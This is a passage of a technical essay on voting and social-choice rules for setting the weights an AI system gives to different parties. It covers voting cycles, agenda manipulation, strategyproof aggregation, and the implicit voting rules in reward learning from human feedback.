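With three or more weights, cycles can arise without an unusual set of policies. As before, a system has 12 units to share among three parties, and each party's utility equals its share. This time the system maximises a weighted Nash product, which multiplies the parties' utilities after raising each to the power of that party's weight. Each party therefore gets a fraction of the 12 units equal to its weight. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each represent one party and want as much weight for it as possible.

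| Proposal | Weights | Units for each party |
|---|---|---|
| x | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 7.2, 4.8, 0 |
| y | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0, 7.2, 4.8 |
| z | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 4.8, 0, 7.2 |

Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to x, voters 1 and 3 prefer z to y, and voters 1 and 2 prefer x to z. Whichever proposal the group adopts, two of the three voters want to replace it with another.

Equal weights can also be outvoted. They lose to (0.5, 0.5, 0), because voters 1 and 2 each gain a sixth of the total. Every set of weights loses to some other set, because at least one party has a positive weight and the other two voters can always agree to divide that weight between them.

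Baum describes one way to resolve a voting cycle, which is to ask how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. This could at least rule out H among F, G and H, where the totals are 17, 17 and 15. It doesn't help with x, y and z, because each of them gives one party 7.2 units, another 4.8 and another nothing. It also requires the voters' strengths of preference to be on one scale, the same problem the designer had to solve for the parties' utilities. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If two such people disagree, their preferences would be infinitely strong in opposite directions.

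### Plott's condition

Voters might be less selfish than this. Each could have an ideal set of weights and prefer proposals closer to it. The possible sets of three weights that add up to 1 form a triangle, so the voters' ideals are points in a plane, where the median of points on a line has no exact counterpart.

Charles Plott found in 1967 when an unbeaten point exists in such a space. With an odd number of voters, no two of whom have the same ideal, one voter's ideal must lie at the point itself. The others must form pairs whose ideals lie on a straight line through the point, on opposite sides of it. The following five voters meet the condition:

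| Voter | Ideal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |

Voter 1's ideal is halfway between those of voters 2 and 3, and halfway between those of voters 4 and 5. Any proposal that moves away from voter 1's ideal towards one member of a pair moves away from the other, so at most two voters can prefer the change.

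But suppose voter 5 wants something slightly different, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The proposal (0.38, 0.43, 0.19) is now closer than (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to the ideals of voters 3, 4 and 5, so it wins by three votes to two. Every other point also loses to some alternative. The condition is so strict that real voters will almost never meet it by chance.

*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends this condition to electorates so large that a smooth distribution can represent them. For every range of directions, as many voters must want to move the outcome in those directions as in the opposite ones.

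### McKelvey's result

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that when every point loses a majority vote to some other point, the voting cycle generally extends to virtually the whole space. A sequence of majority votes can then lead from almost any point to almost any other, even to a Pareto-dominated one, where some alternative is better for every voter.

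Miller explains how this happens using the yolk. When the number of voters is odd, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If Plott's condition holds, all these lines cross at one point. Otherwise they cross in a central region, and wherever the current proposal lies, some other point both beats it and lies further from the yolk's centre. A chain of votes can therefore move outwards until it reaches a point so remote that almost any other point beats it, and then jump to any chosen destination.

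The size of the yolk also limits how fast this can happen. If its radius is r, no winning proposal can be more than 2r further from the centre than the proposal it replaces. If r is 0.02, moving from the centre to a point 0.4 away takes at least ten votes. Miller thinks the chaos is overstated for this reason, and because the winning proposals would have to jump back and forth across the space. When the voters' ideals are nearly symmetrical, the outcomes of majority rule tend to stay near the middle unless somebody deliberately steers them away.

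*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can beat the mean voter's favourite if replacing it requires a 64% majority.

### What the agenda setter can do

Whoever chooses the proposals and their order is best placed to steer the vote. Suppose the three selfish voters start with equal weights, and voter 1 makes the proposals.

1. Voter 1 proposes (0.65, 0.35, 0). Voter 2's party gains slightly, so voters 1 and 2 pass it.
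2. Voter 1 then proposes (0.98, 0, 0.02). Voter 3's party now has nothing and would gain 0.02, so voters 1 and 3 pass it.

Two majority votes have given one party 98% of the weight, and two of the three voters prefer the equal weights they started with.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what an agenda setter needs to exploit McKelvey's result: knowledge of everyone's preferences, voters who will vote for tiny improvements, and freedom over the number and order of proposals. In many legislatures the status quo enters the voting last, so a proposal must beat it to be adopted. Under that rule, voter 1 could get a weight of at most just under 2/3, because some other voter would have to receive more than the original 1/3.

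The analysis also covers voters who look ahead. In the example, voter 2 should see that accepting 0.35 now leads to getting nothing later. If the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance, foresight limits what the setter can achieve. The outcome cannot then be an option that loses to the status quo and beats only options that the status quo also beats.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that foresight gives much less protection when the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last result. The argument works backwards from the final vote. If the voters reject (0.65, 0.35, 0) in the first of two rounds, voter 1 can propose it again in the second, and voter 2 will accept it because the only alternative left is equal weights. Voter 3's party then gets nothing. If the voters accept it in the first round, voter 1 will propose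 (0.98, 0, 0.02) in the second. Voter 3 therefore does better by supporting the first proposal, even though that proposal gives voter 3's party nothing. The same two proposals pass as before, but with foresight the first one passes with voter 3's support instead of voter 2's.

The paper's general result concerns an agenda setter who is separate from the voters. She gets her favourite outcome from any starting point if there are enough rounds and if every other outcome has an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. Three rounds are enough when the group is dividing a fixed total by simple majority. In the paper's example with four options, all three voters prefer the starting option to the final one.

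For voters with ideal points, the condition almost always holds in three or more dimensions but typically fails in one or two. Weights for three parties have two dimensions and weights for four have three, so adding a party to the ballot can strengthen the setter even if nobody disputes that party's weight. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which a setter has far less power when voting can continue indefinitely, since no outcome is final. A developer who writes the proposals for a vote on weights and also sets its closing date has both powers that the setter needs for this result.

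### Taking all the weight from a minority

A majority can take everything from a minority even if it doesn't control the agenda. In the three-party example, A and B can vote to give themselves weights of 0.5 each and M a weight of 0. The system then selects P, which gives M only 1. If the system instead divided the 12 units by the weighted Nash product, M would get nothing.

In the original table, this vote leaves M no worse off than equal weights would, since both select P. The danger is greater when the system has more options. Suppose it finds a new policy that gives A, B and M utilities of 10.4, 6.4 and 0. With equal weights it keeps P, because P's total utility is 17 and the new policy's is 16.8. With M's weight at zero it switches to the new policy, because only A and B count and each of them gains 0.4. M loses the one unit it had. Once a party has no weight, the system will accept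 any loss to that party for any gain to the others, even if nobody intends the harm.

The new policy also gives B a reason of its own to join A against M. B had none before, because it was indifferent between P and Q. A designer who checks only the policies available today may conclude that no majority wants to exclude anyone, and then find that such a majority forms when the system learns to do more.

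A vote on p is less dangerous in this respect, because a power mean treats all parties alike, so voters can't use it to single one out. If the ballot allows values of p up to 1, the most A and B can obtain is the equal-weight sum, which selects P over the new policy, so M keeps its 1 unit but gets no more.

Baum calls this kind of outcome the "tyranny of the majority". If enough copies of M could vote, A and B would be the minority at risk.

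### Voting on each weight separately

A designer might try to avoid cycles by holding a separate vote on each weight, so that Black's theorem applies to each one. Suppose three voters want the following weights:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

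Each of the three votes has a clear winner, the median, but the three medians add up to 1.5. They are not a valid set of weights, even though the weights on every ballot add up to 1. Conitzer and colleagues mention a wider group of such problems, in which consistent individual judgements combine into a collective judgement that contradicts itself.

The obvious fix is to divide each median by the total, which gives each party a weight of one third. The voters didn't choose these weights, even though they look fair, since every voter wanted each party to have either half the weight or none. The method also fails if the ballots are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because all three medians are 0 and we can't divide by their total.

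Another fix is to vote on two of the weights and give the third party whatever remains. With the ballots in the table, the two medians add up to 1, so the third party gets no weight, and the designer chooses which party that is by deciding which weight to leave off the ballot. If parties 1, 2 and 3 are A, B and M, leaving out A's weight gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the system selects Q. If B's or M's weight is left out instead, the system selects P.

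Legislatures often vote on one dimension of an issue at a time, and Miller notes that this always produces an outcome that no change to a single dimension can beat. But a proposal that changes two dimensions together can usually beat it, and the outcome depends on the choice of dimensions. Voting this way is particularly awkward for weights, because raising one always means lowering another.

### When Arrow's theorem applies

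These difficulties are related to a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As Conitzer and colleagues state it, the theorem concerns a rule that turns individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
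- How the group ranks x and y depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preference between any two options always prevails. Majority rule isn't a dictatorship, so it can't meet all four conditions. It fails the second whenever there is a cycle.

The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of utilities on a common scale, because the sum uses more than the parties' rankings. With equal weights, the sum never cycles, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, and its comparison of P with Q depends only on what the parties get under those two. Multiplying M's utilities by 10 leaves M's ranking unchanged but changes the option with the highest sum from P to R. A rule based only on rankings would choose the same option in both cases.

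This escape works only if the strengths of preferences can be compared between parties. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds if a rule takes into account how strongly each individual prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between individuals. On the 0-to-1 scale, the comparison of two policies can depend on a third, as when adding a policy that everyone rejected broke the tie between P and Q.

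Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not trouble AI systems, because it rests on two constraints they might not face: the inability to compare people's preferences, and the need to give people an incentive to report honestly. He is right about comparison. Honest reporting isn't one of the four conditions, though, and the theorem holds even if everyone is truthful. (Strategic voting is the subject of separate theorems.)

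Arrow's theorem can still apply to a vote on a system's weights even when the system's utilities are comparable. The objective adds up utilities, but voters who rank sets of weights provide only rankings, and the theorem applies to rankings. Having voters rate the sets instead would avoid the problem only if their ratings were comparable. Single-peaked preferences also avoid it, because the rule then has to handle only rankings that fit along one line, so the theorem's first condition doesn't hold.

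Most rules for larger ballots do not satisfy the fourth condition, and they can then select different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which the majorities form a cycle by margins of 12 to 11, 13 to 10 and 15 to 8. Three well-known voting rules each select a different winner in this example.

### The case for majority rule

For a choice between two options, majority rule has a strong justification. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes each vote between x and y as 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for indifference. In those terms, the conditions are:

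1. The rule always gives exactly one result: x, y or a tie.
2. It treats all voters alike, so exchanging two people's votes changes nothing.
3. It treats both options alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result.
4. If the result is a tie or a win for x, and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

The proof is short. By the second condition, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so by the third condition the result must be a tie. By the fourth, one additional vote for either side breaks the tie in that side's favor, and more votes for that side can't undo its win, so the rule must be majority rule.

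May's theorem supports a vote between two sets of weights, for instance equal weights and a proposed change. It doesn't cover a choice among three or more, since the winner of each pair may lose to another option. *May's theorem in one dimension* (Duggan 2017) extends the result to options on a line. With an odd number of voters who have single-peaked preferences and are never indifferent, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike and options alike, respects unanimous preferences and never cycles. This is good support for a vote on a single weight when voters have definite views about it. This version of the theorem doesn't apply to the three-party example because B is indifferent between P and Q.

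The conditions are also less attractive for setting weights than for ordinary decisions. The second guarantees equality only among voters, so A and B can still vote to reduce M's weight to zero, and the rule doesn't protect a party that has no vote. The third forbids any bias between options, but a designer has good reason to make it harder to pass a proposal that removes all of a party's weight than one that doesn't.

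Equality among voters still has value, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrates. Tay learned from the people who interacted with it, and a small group of persistent users taught it to write obscenities. Baum compares this to letting people vote as often as they like, and suggests that giving each person an equal say might have produced a better result. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers may have reasons to count some people's judgements more than others', for example because some people are more experienced or because some merely repeat what others think. Those reasons are stronger for factual questions, such as whether a response is accurate, than for the question of how much each party's interests should count.

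The other main argument for a vote is legitimacy. People have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them, and designers who set the weights themselves impose their own values on everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues also expect consulting a wider group to make people more willing to accept the system. Baum argues, however, that a vote only reduces how much designers impose their values, since they still have to design the vote.

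This argument is weakest when the same party always loses, which is also when the weights matter most. People often accept losing a vote because they expect to win others. But if A and B have the same interests on every question about M, M's representatives will lose every time, and holding a vote gives them little reason to accept the result. If different majorities form on different questions, as they do with x, y and z, each party can hope to win later, so the cycles that make majority rule unstable can also make it easier for losers to accept.

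### Who decides how many votes each voter has

Before anyone can vote on the weights, someone has to decide how much each vote counts. Deciding that by a vote would raise the same problem again, which Baum describes as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote".

If each representative's share of the votes equals their party's current weight, one party can end up with all the votes. Suppose the three selfish voters start with equal weights. Voters 1 and 2 together have two-thirds of the votes and pass (0.6, 0.4, 0). Voter 1 now has 60% of the votes and can pass (1, 0, 0) alone. After that nobody else has a vote, so the others cannot reverse the change in a later ballot. Keeping voting power separate from the weights at least lets those who lose one ballot vote in the next.

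A vote also can't reliably show who should have been allowed to take part in it. Suppose A and B want to exclude three machines that want to be included. The machines win three to two if they can vote on the question, and lose two to none if they can't. Either electorate would vote to keep itself as it is, so the result depends only on who could vote at the start.

Grouping the voters raises the same problem. Baum notes that the boundaries of electoral districts can decide an election even when every person has one vote. A developer could get three different sets of weights from the same people, depending on whether each country, each user group or each individual gets one vote. The developer has to choose among these arrangements before the vote and defend the choice on other grounds, such as the equality of voters, because the result of the vote cannot justify it.

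## Voting rules that limit or replace a simple majority

A majority vote on weights can cycle, and it can leave a party with no weight. A designer who still wants a vote can limit what a majority may decide, or combine the ballots differently. Under most of the alternatives, some voters do better by misreporting what they want.

### Voters who misreport

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, applies to rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

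Under the Borda count, a voter can gain by lying about their ranking. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. In the three-party example, A ranks the policies P, Q, R and M ranks them R, Q, P. B likes P and Q equally, so B gives each 1.5 points.

| Ballots | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | P or Q |
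| A moves Q to last place | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | P |
| M moves Q to first place | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | Q |
| A and M both do so | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | P or Q |

Each party gains by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, they are back at the original tie.

The theorem leaves three ways out: offer only two options, rely on voters whose preferences have a particular shape, or use chance.

### One weight: mean or median

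Suppose three voters want M's weight to be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the system uses the mean, 0.67. If the first voter reports 0.3 instead of 0.5, the mean falls to 0.6, which is closer to what that voter wants. Reporting 0 brings it to exactly 0.5. A false report of this size can change the policy, because the three-party system switches from Q to R when M's weight passes two-thirds (if A and B share the rest equally).

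The median is 0.6 whether the first voter reports 0.5, 0.3 or 0, and a report above 0.6 would only move it further from the value that voter prefers. The median is therefore strategyproof for voters with single-peaked preferences.

Hervé Moulin found all the rules of this kind in 1980. His theorem, as Freeman, Pennock and colleagues restate it in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), covers rules that treat voters alike and never jump when a ballot changes slightly. With n voters, such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of the n real ballots and n + 1 fixed ballots, which the designer chooses in advance. The fixed ballots give the designer a lot of freedom:

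- With an odd number of voters, putting half the fixed ballots at 0 and half at 1 gives the ordinary median.
- If every fixed ballot is at least 0.1, the weight can't fall below 0.1.
- With five voters and fixed ballots at 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, the weight moves away from 1/3 only if four of the five want to move it in the same direction.
- Spacing the fixed ballots evenly from 0 to 1 makes the result proportional when voters want all or nothing.

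The last arrangement matters most to a minority. Suppose 100 voters want to give all the weight to one party and 99 want to give it all to another. The ordinary median gives the first party all the weight, while evenly spaced ballots give it 100/199, or about 50.3%.

All of this depends on single-peaked preferences over the weight. With policies F, G and H from the previous section, A prefers both a low and a high weight on M to one in the middle. If all three parties report the weights that produce their favourite policies, the median selects G and A gets 3. If A instead reports a high weight, the median selects H and A gets 6.

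### Several weights that must add up to 1

Separate medians for several weights usually don't add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues solve this problem for a town that divides a budget among projects, and the method works equally well for dividing weight among parties. They assume that voters judge a result by its distance from their ideal, meaning the gaps on all the weights added together. The method is as follows:

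1. Add n + 1 fixed ballots to the vote on each weight, all starting at 0. Every median is then 0.
2. Raise the fixed ballots gradually, on a schedule announced in advance. The medians rise with them.
3. Stop when the medians add up to 1, and use them as the weights.

In the version they call independent markets, the fixed ballots stay evenly spaced at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt (but never above 1), and t grows. In their example with three voters, the process stops at t = 0.2:

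| | A | B | M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Separate medians | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Independent markets | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The result is easier to picture if each voter gets one credit per party, which they can spend on that party or keep, and the weights are proportional to the credits spent. Each voter spends credits on parties that have less weight than the voter wants and keeps the credits for parties that have more. Here A and B end up with two credits each and M with one.

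A voter who lies about a weight can only push that weight's median away from the voter's ideal, as in a vote on a single weight. The fixed ballots then move to bring the sum of the weights back to 1. That movement may help the liar, but Freeman and colleagues prove that it never helps more than the lie has already hurt.

The guarantee covers individuals but not groups. Suppose A, B and M each have one voter who wants as much weight as possible for that party. Honest ballots give each party a third of the weight. If A and B both vote for (0.5, 0.5, 0), the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so both gain at M's expense. The pact is hard to maintain because B could vote only for itself at the last moment and get 0.5, leaving A with 0.25. But A and B could maintain it if each could see the other's ballot.

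Independent markets can also return weights that every voter likes less than some alternative. If one voter asks for (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another for (0.8, 0, 0.2), the rule returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Freeman and colleagues prove that only one rule in this family is always Pareto-optimal for the voters. That rule raises the fixed ballots one at a time, which minimises the voters' total distance from the result, and it gives everything to the larger side in the case of 100 voters against 99. Their proof uses examples with at least as many parties as the square of the number of voters, so it gives little information about how much is lost when many voters set three weights.

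*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (De Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows that truthful rules exist outside this family, but that the known limits on fairness also apply to them if they treat voters alike, treat options alike and never change the result suddenly when votes change slightly. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on both of Freeman and colleagues' rules to study budgets that come in whole units, which would suit weights that can change only in fixed steps.

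The assumption about distance is the weak point for a system with few policies. Voters who know the policy changes only at certain thresholds have no reason to care how far apart two sets of weights are if both select the same policy.

### Minimum weights and supermajorities

A designer could guarantee each party a minimum weight before any vote and let the majority divide the rest. This prevents a weight of zero, but it doesn't guarantee anybody a decent outcome. The new policy from the previous section has utilities of 10.4, 6.4 and 0. If M has a guaranteed weight of 0.1 and A and B split the other 0.9 equally, the new policy scores 7.56 and P scores 7.3, so M still gets nothing. The minimum would have to be above 2/7, or about 0.29, for P to win and M to keep its one unit, and a policy with larger gains for A and B would require a higher minimum. Guaranteeing M a utility of at least 1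 would be more direct, since it excludes the new policy whatever the weights are.

Minimum weights don't stop cycles either, because the voters still have to divide the remaining weight. With a fixed minimum, each additional party leaves less to divide, and if ten parties are each guaranteed 0.1, the minimums use up all the weight and there is nothing to vote on.

Requiring a supermajority makes changes harder, but selfish voters can still meet almost any threshold. If each of n parties has one voter, n − 1 of them can gain by dividing the remaining party's weight among themselves. Only a threshold above (n − 1)/n prevents this, and it requires a unanimous vote. The weights then stay at their starting values, even if those were unfair. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% threshold applies to electorates without sharply separated camps.

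A supermajority rule increases the number of copies needed to take over a vote. Three machines can outvote two humans under simple majority rule, but six are needed if a change requires three-quarters of the votes. However, under the three-quarters rule, one machine among three voters can block every change.

### Drawing a voter at random

The system could instead draw one ballot at random and follow it. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the whole outcome. Gibbard proved in 1978 that chance allows few other strategyproof rules, since each must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options.

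In the three-party example, A's ballot selects P and M's selects R. If B's ballot selects P or Q by a coin toss, the expected utilities are 7.33 for A, 5.33 for B and 2.33 for M. M does better than under P, and no majority can take away its one-in-three chance of having its ballot drawn. But the draw is not Pareto-optimal, because choosing Q with probability 2/3 and P otherwise gives A and M the same expected utilities and raises B's from 5.33 to 6.

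The parties also bear a large risk if the system draws only once, because M gets 1 whenever A's ballot is drawn. Averaging the ballots would remove that risk but bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

### Counting how strongly voters care

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel about a question by giving each voter a budget of credits to spend on votes. Casting v votes on a question uses v² credits, so a voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one question or 5 on each of four. Since each additional vote uses more credits than the last, a voter with twice as much at stake as another should cast about twice as many votes, if both value credits equally and think an extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome.

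Under those conditions, the side with more at stake in total wins. A and B each gain 0.4 from replacing P with the new policy, and M loses 1. A simple majority approves the change by two votes to one, but quadratic voting rejects it because M buys more votes than A and B combined. In a choice between P and Q, A has 4 units at stake and M has 2, so P wins. Quadratic voting therefore protects a minority only when the minority has more to lose in total than the majority has to gain.

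The assumption that credits are worth the same to everyone brings back the problem of putting the parties' utilities on one scale. This assumption is particularly hard to justify for machines, which may have nothing else to spend credits on. Quadratic voting is also unusually vulnerable to copying. Four copies that share a budget of 100 credits can buy 5 votes each, or 20 in total, while a single voter with the same budget can buy only 10. Copies gain no such advantage under "one person, one vote" if they have to share a single vote.

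### Voting on policies instead of weights

Alamdari and colleagues choose a policy using the parties' rankings of policies instead of weights. Listing all the policies is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of states, so they use the visit frequencies d(s, a) from the linear programme for maximin. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, in which each point corresponds to a policy. A party's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that the party likes no better than that one.

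In the three-party example, the solid is a triangle with corners P, Q and R, and its other points are mixtures of these policies. Q has a rank of 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 2/3 for M. The ranks of the three unmixed policies happen to equal their values on the 0-to-1 scale, but ranks and values differ for mixtures. For example, an even mixture of P and Q gives A a scaled value of 2/3 and a rank of 5/6.

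Several rules can use these ranks:

- **Borda** adds up the parties' ranks. A and M have exactly opposite preferences, so their ranks always total 1, and every mixture of P and Q ties.
- **Approval** counts the parties whose rank for a policy is at least some level α. If α is 1, a party approves only its favourites, and P wins with the approval of A and B.
- **The proportional veto core** gives a group with x% of the parties a veto over x% of the policies. M is a third of the parties, so it can block any policy whose rank for M is below 1/3. This excludes P and guarantees M a utility of about 2.4.
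- **Quantile fairness** makes the lowest rank as high as possible. The best policy is about 13% P and 87% Q, which has a rank of at least 1/2 for everyone and gives A, B and M utilities of about 6.5, 6 and 2.7.

Quantile fairness is a form of maximin that doesn't require comparable utility levels. Z, the fourth party whose very low utilities determined the maximin choice, has no effect here, because the chosen mixture has a rank of 0.625 for Z. Copies of M have no effect either, because they have the same ranks as M.

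Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every party, however many parties there are. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. That policy doesn't depend on the parties' preferences, so their method searches for the highest rank that a single policy can reach for every party.

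Like the 0-to-1 scale, the ranks depend on which options the designer includes. Adding the dominated policy S, with utilities of 4, 4 and 0, raises Q's Borda score to 2.47 and P's only to 2.08. A party can also gain by lying. Under quantile fairness, if A claims that Q is as bad for it as R, A's utility rises from 6.54 to 6.56 and B's falls from 6 to 5.4.

Alamdari and colleagues expect the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to have a counterpart for policies, but they think manipulation would be difficult if the system infers each party's rewards from its behaviour. A party would then have to act against its own interests in a way that misled the system as intended.

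Some of these rules are hard to compute. If each party approves only policies that give it the highest return it could get, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even approximating the highest number of approvals well is hard. The problem is also NP-hard for any α above 7/8, but it becomes easy when α is at most 1/e, because some policy then has everyone's approval. It is not known whether finding the policy with the best Borda score is hard, but a quantile-fair policy with lowest rank q always achieves at least a fraction q of that score. Points in the veto core and quantile-fair policies can both be found efficiently, given a way to estimate volumes.

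The experiments simulated an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each party cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when an incident occurs there. The first two columns below are for five parties with one warehouse each, and the last two are for ten parties with random sets of warehouses. The Gini index measures inequality (lower is more equal), and the Nash score is the n-th root of the Nash product. Both use returns on the 0-to-1 scale.

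| Rule | Gini, 5 parties | Nash, 5 parties | Gini, 10 parties | Nash, 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The sum and leximin do badly partly because the researchers multiplied each party's penalties by a random factor, applied these two rules to the resulting returns, and then scored every rule on rescaled returns. The results therefore don't show that Borda would beat a sum of properly scaled utilities. If the larger penalties reflected real differences in what the parties had at stake, the rescaled scores would be misleading.

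With 243 states and ten parties, sampling random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say going beyond thousands of states and parties will require better algorithms.

### The voting rules inside reward learning

Developers of language models already use voting rules to combine conflicting preferences, usually without stating which rule they use. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research identifying these rules. In standard reward learning, a developer fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons, using the same formula for choice probabilities that Zhong and colleagues use for each party. In the idealised case of unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. A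 response's Borda score here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The best fit matches each response's average predicted win rate to its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

Before reward learning, some developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Suppose three annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins 70% of its comparisons on average and X wins 60%, so ordinary reward learning prefers Y. With majority labels, X wins both its contests and comes first, although two of the five annotators like it least. A seemingly technical data-cleaning step can therefore change whether a minority's strong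 objection affects the ranking.

Borda also depends on which responses the annotators compare. If the sample contains four paraphrases of Y instead of one, each wins only 58% of its comparisons, because votes are split when the paraphrases are compared with each other. X then comes first with 60%. Language models often produce such paraphrases. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

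Real reward models depart from the ideal because they must score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can therefore score one response above a second even when every annotator prefers the second. Training then violates the weakest form of the Pareto principle.

The survey also covers maximal lotteries, which allow majority cycles instead of forcing the responses into a ranking. A maximal lottery chooses a response at random, with probabilities such that the population doesn't, on average, prefer any other lottery. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, the margins in the cycle are 1, 3 and 7 votes. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities are 1/11, 3/11 and 7/11. But when one response beats all the others, the lottery always selects it, so a majority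 that agrees on its first choice still decides the outcome alone.

Maximal lotteries have an advantage when comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and η measures how consistently annotators pick the response they like better. When η is large, the best possible average utility can be at least about η times the Borda winner's, and perhaps closer to η² times. With a maximal lottery, this ratio is at most about η/2, and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio when each annotator makes only one comparison.

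### The price of truthful feedback

If reward learning is a kind of vote, annotators may have reasons to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof. In the paper's example, response a has feature values (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Annotator 1 values only the first feature, while annotator 2 gives each feature a weight of 1/2.

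| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Annotator 1, claiming to hate the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest answers, the lowest utility is 0.5 under *a* and 0.375 under *b*, so maximin selects *a*. If annotator 1 falsely reports a strong dislike of the second feature, *a* appears much worse. Maximin then selects *b*, and annotator 1 gets a utility of 0.75. Methods that maximise average utility are also vulnerable to dishonest answers. One annotator can make the result of these methods almost worthless by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about.

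Requiring complete strategyproofness can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, however much data it has. For example, consider a rule that draws an annotator at random and selects that annotator's favourite response. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. The rule always selects somebody's favourite, for a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 10. By Gibbard's theorem, no other strategyproof rule does much better in cases like this.

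Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate truthfulness. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, then takes the median across annotators for each feature. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n).

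To avoid the theorem, they assume that the system can set every feature independently, for instance making a response longer without making it less formal. Each feature can then be decided separately, and choosing the median is strategyproof. The three-party example doesn't fit this assumption, because no policy can raise M's utility to 4 while A keeps 10.

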